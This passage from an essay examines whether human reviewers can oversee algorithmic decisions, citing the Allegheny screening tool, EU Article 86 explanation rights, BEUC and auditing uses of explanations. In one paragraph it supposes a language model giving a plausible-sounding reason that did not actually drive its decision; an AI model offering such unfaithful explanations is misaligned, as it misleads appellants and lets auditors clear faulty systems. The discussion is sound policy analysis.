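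The Allegheny study is the best counterexample to the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, because the workers did not blindly follow the wrong scores. But their situation was unusually favourable, since they had correct records to consult and experience of working without the tool. Beck and colleagues' annotators also caught most swapped digits, but they missed most errors that took knowledge of the reporting rules to spot. The general claim is therefore too strong, but it is equally unsafe to assume that any reviewer can oversee an algorithm.

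Green wants agencies to justify each system in writing, present evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then obtain approval through a public, democratic process before using the system. He does not propose removing people from decisions or banning algorithms. These requirements would address the problem the experiments expose, which is that reviewers improve accuracy in some settings but not in others. They would also take more work than appointing a reviewer, because the agency would have to record people's decisions with and without the model and compare them with reliable reference labels.

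*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in American proposals for AI in government, and calls for closer scrutiny of the assumption that such review preserves accountability.

### Explanations for appeals and audits

An explanation that does not help a reviewer may still be useful to the person affected by the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" for people affected by decisions made with the help of certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

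BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know the reason for it. Suppose a bank rejects a loan because its records wrongly list an unpaid debt. If an explanation highlights the debt, a reviewer may consider it a good reason for rejection, but the applicant knows that it belongs to someone else. The explanation could therefore fail to help the reviewer and still help the applicant get the decision corrected.

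An auditor can also learn from explanations that are of little use to a reviewer. In a single post, the highlighted name of an ethnic group might seem a reasonable sign of hate speech. If the same name is highlighted in hundreds of harmless posts, the auditor has grounds to suspect that the classifier reacts to the name itself. In Allegheny County, a record of the inputs behind each score could have revealed the unusual number of zeros and shown that the software, not the call workers, was responsible for the wrong scores.

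Both uses require explanations faithful to how the decision came about. If a language model writes a sensible reason that did not affect the decision, the applicant may spend an appeal disputing the wrong thing, and the auditor may clear a faulty system. Faithfulness therefore matters more here than in Fok and Weld's argument about single decisions, where a person mainly needs to verify the answer.

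These purposes are a good reason to require explanations, but they do not answer Green's objection to relying on reviewers. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the legal right may also have little practical effect because it covers only certain high-risk systems and overlaps with an existing right in data-protection law. Appeals would also correct only wrongful rejections, since applicants whom the bank wrongly approved have no reason to complain.
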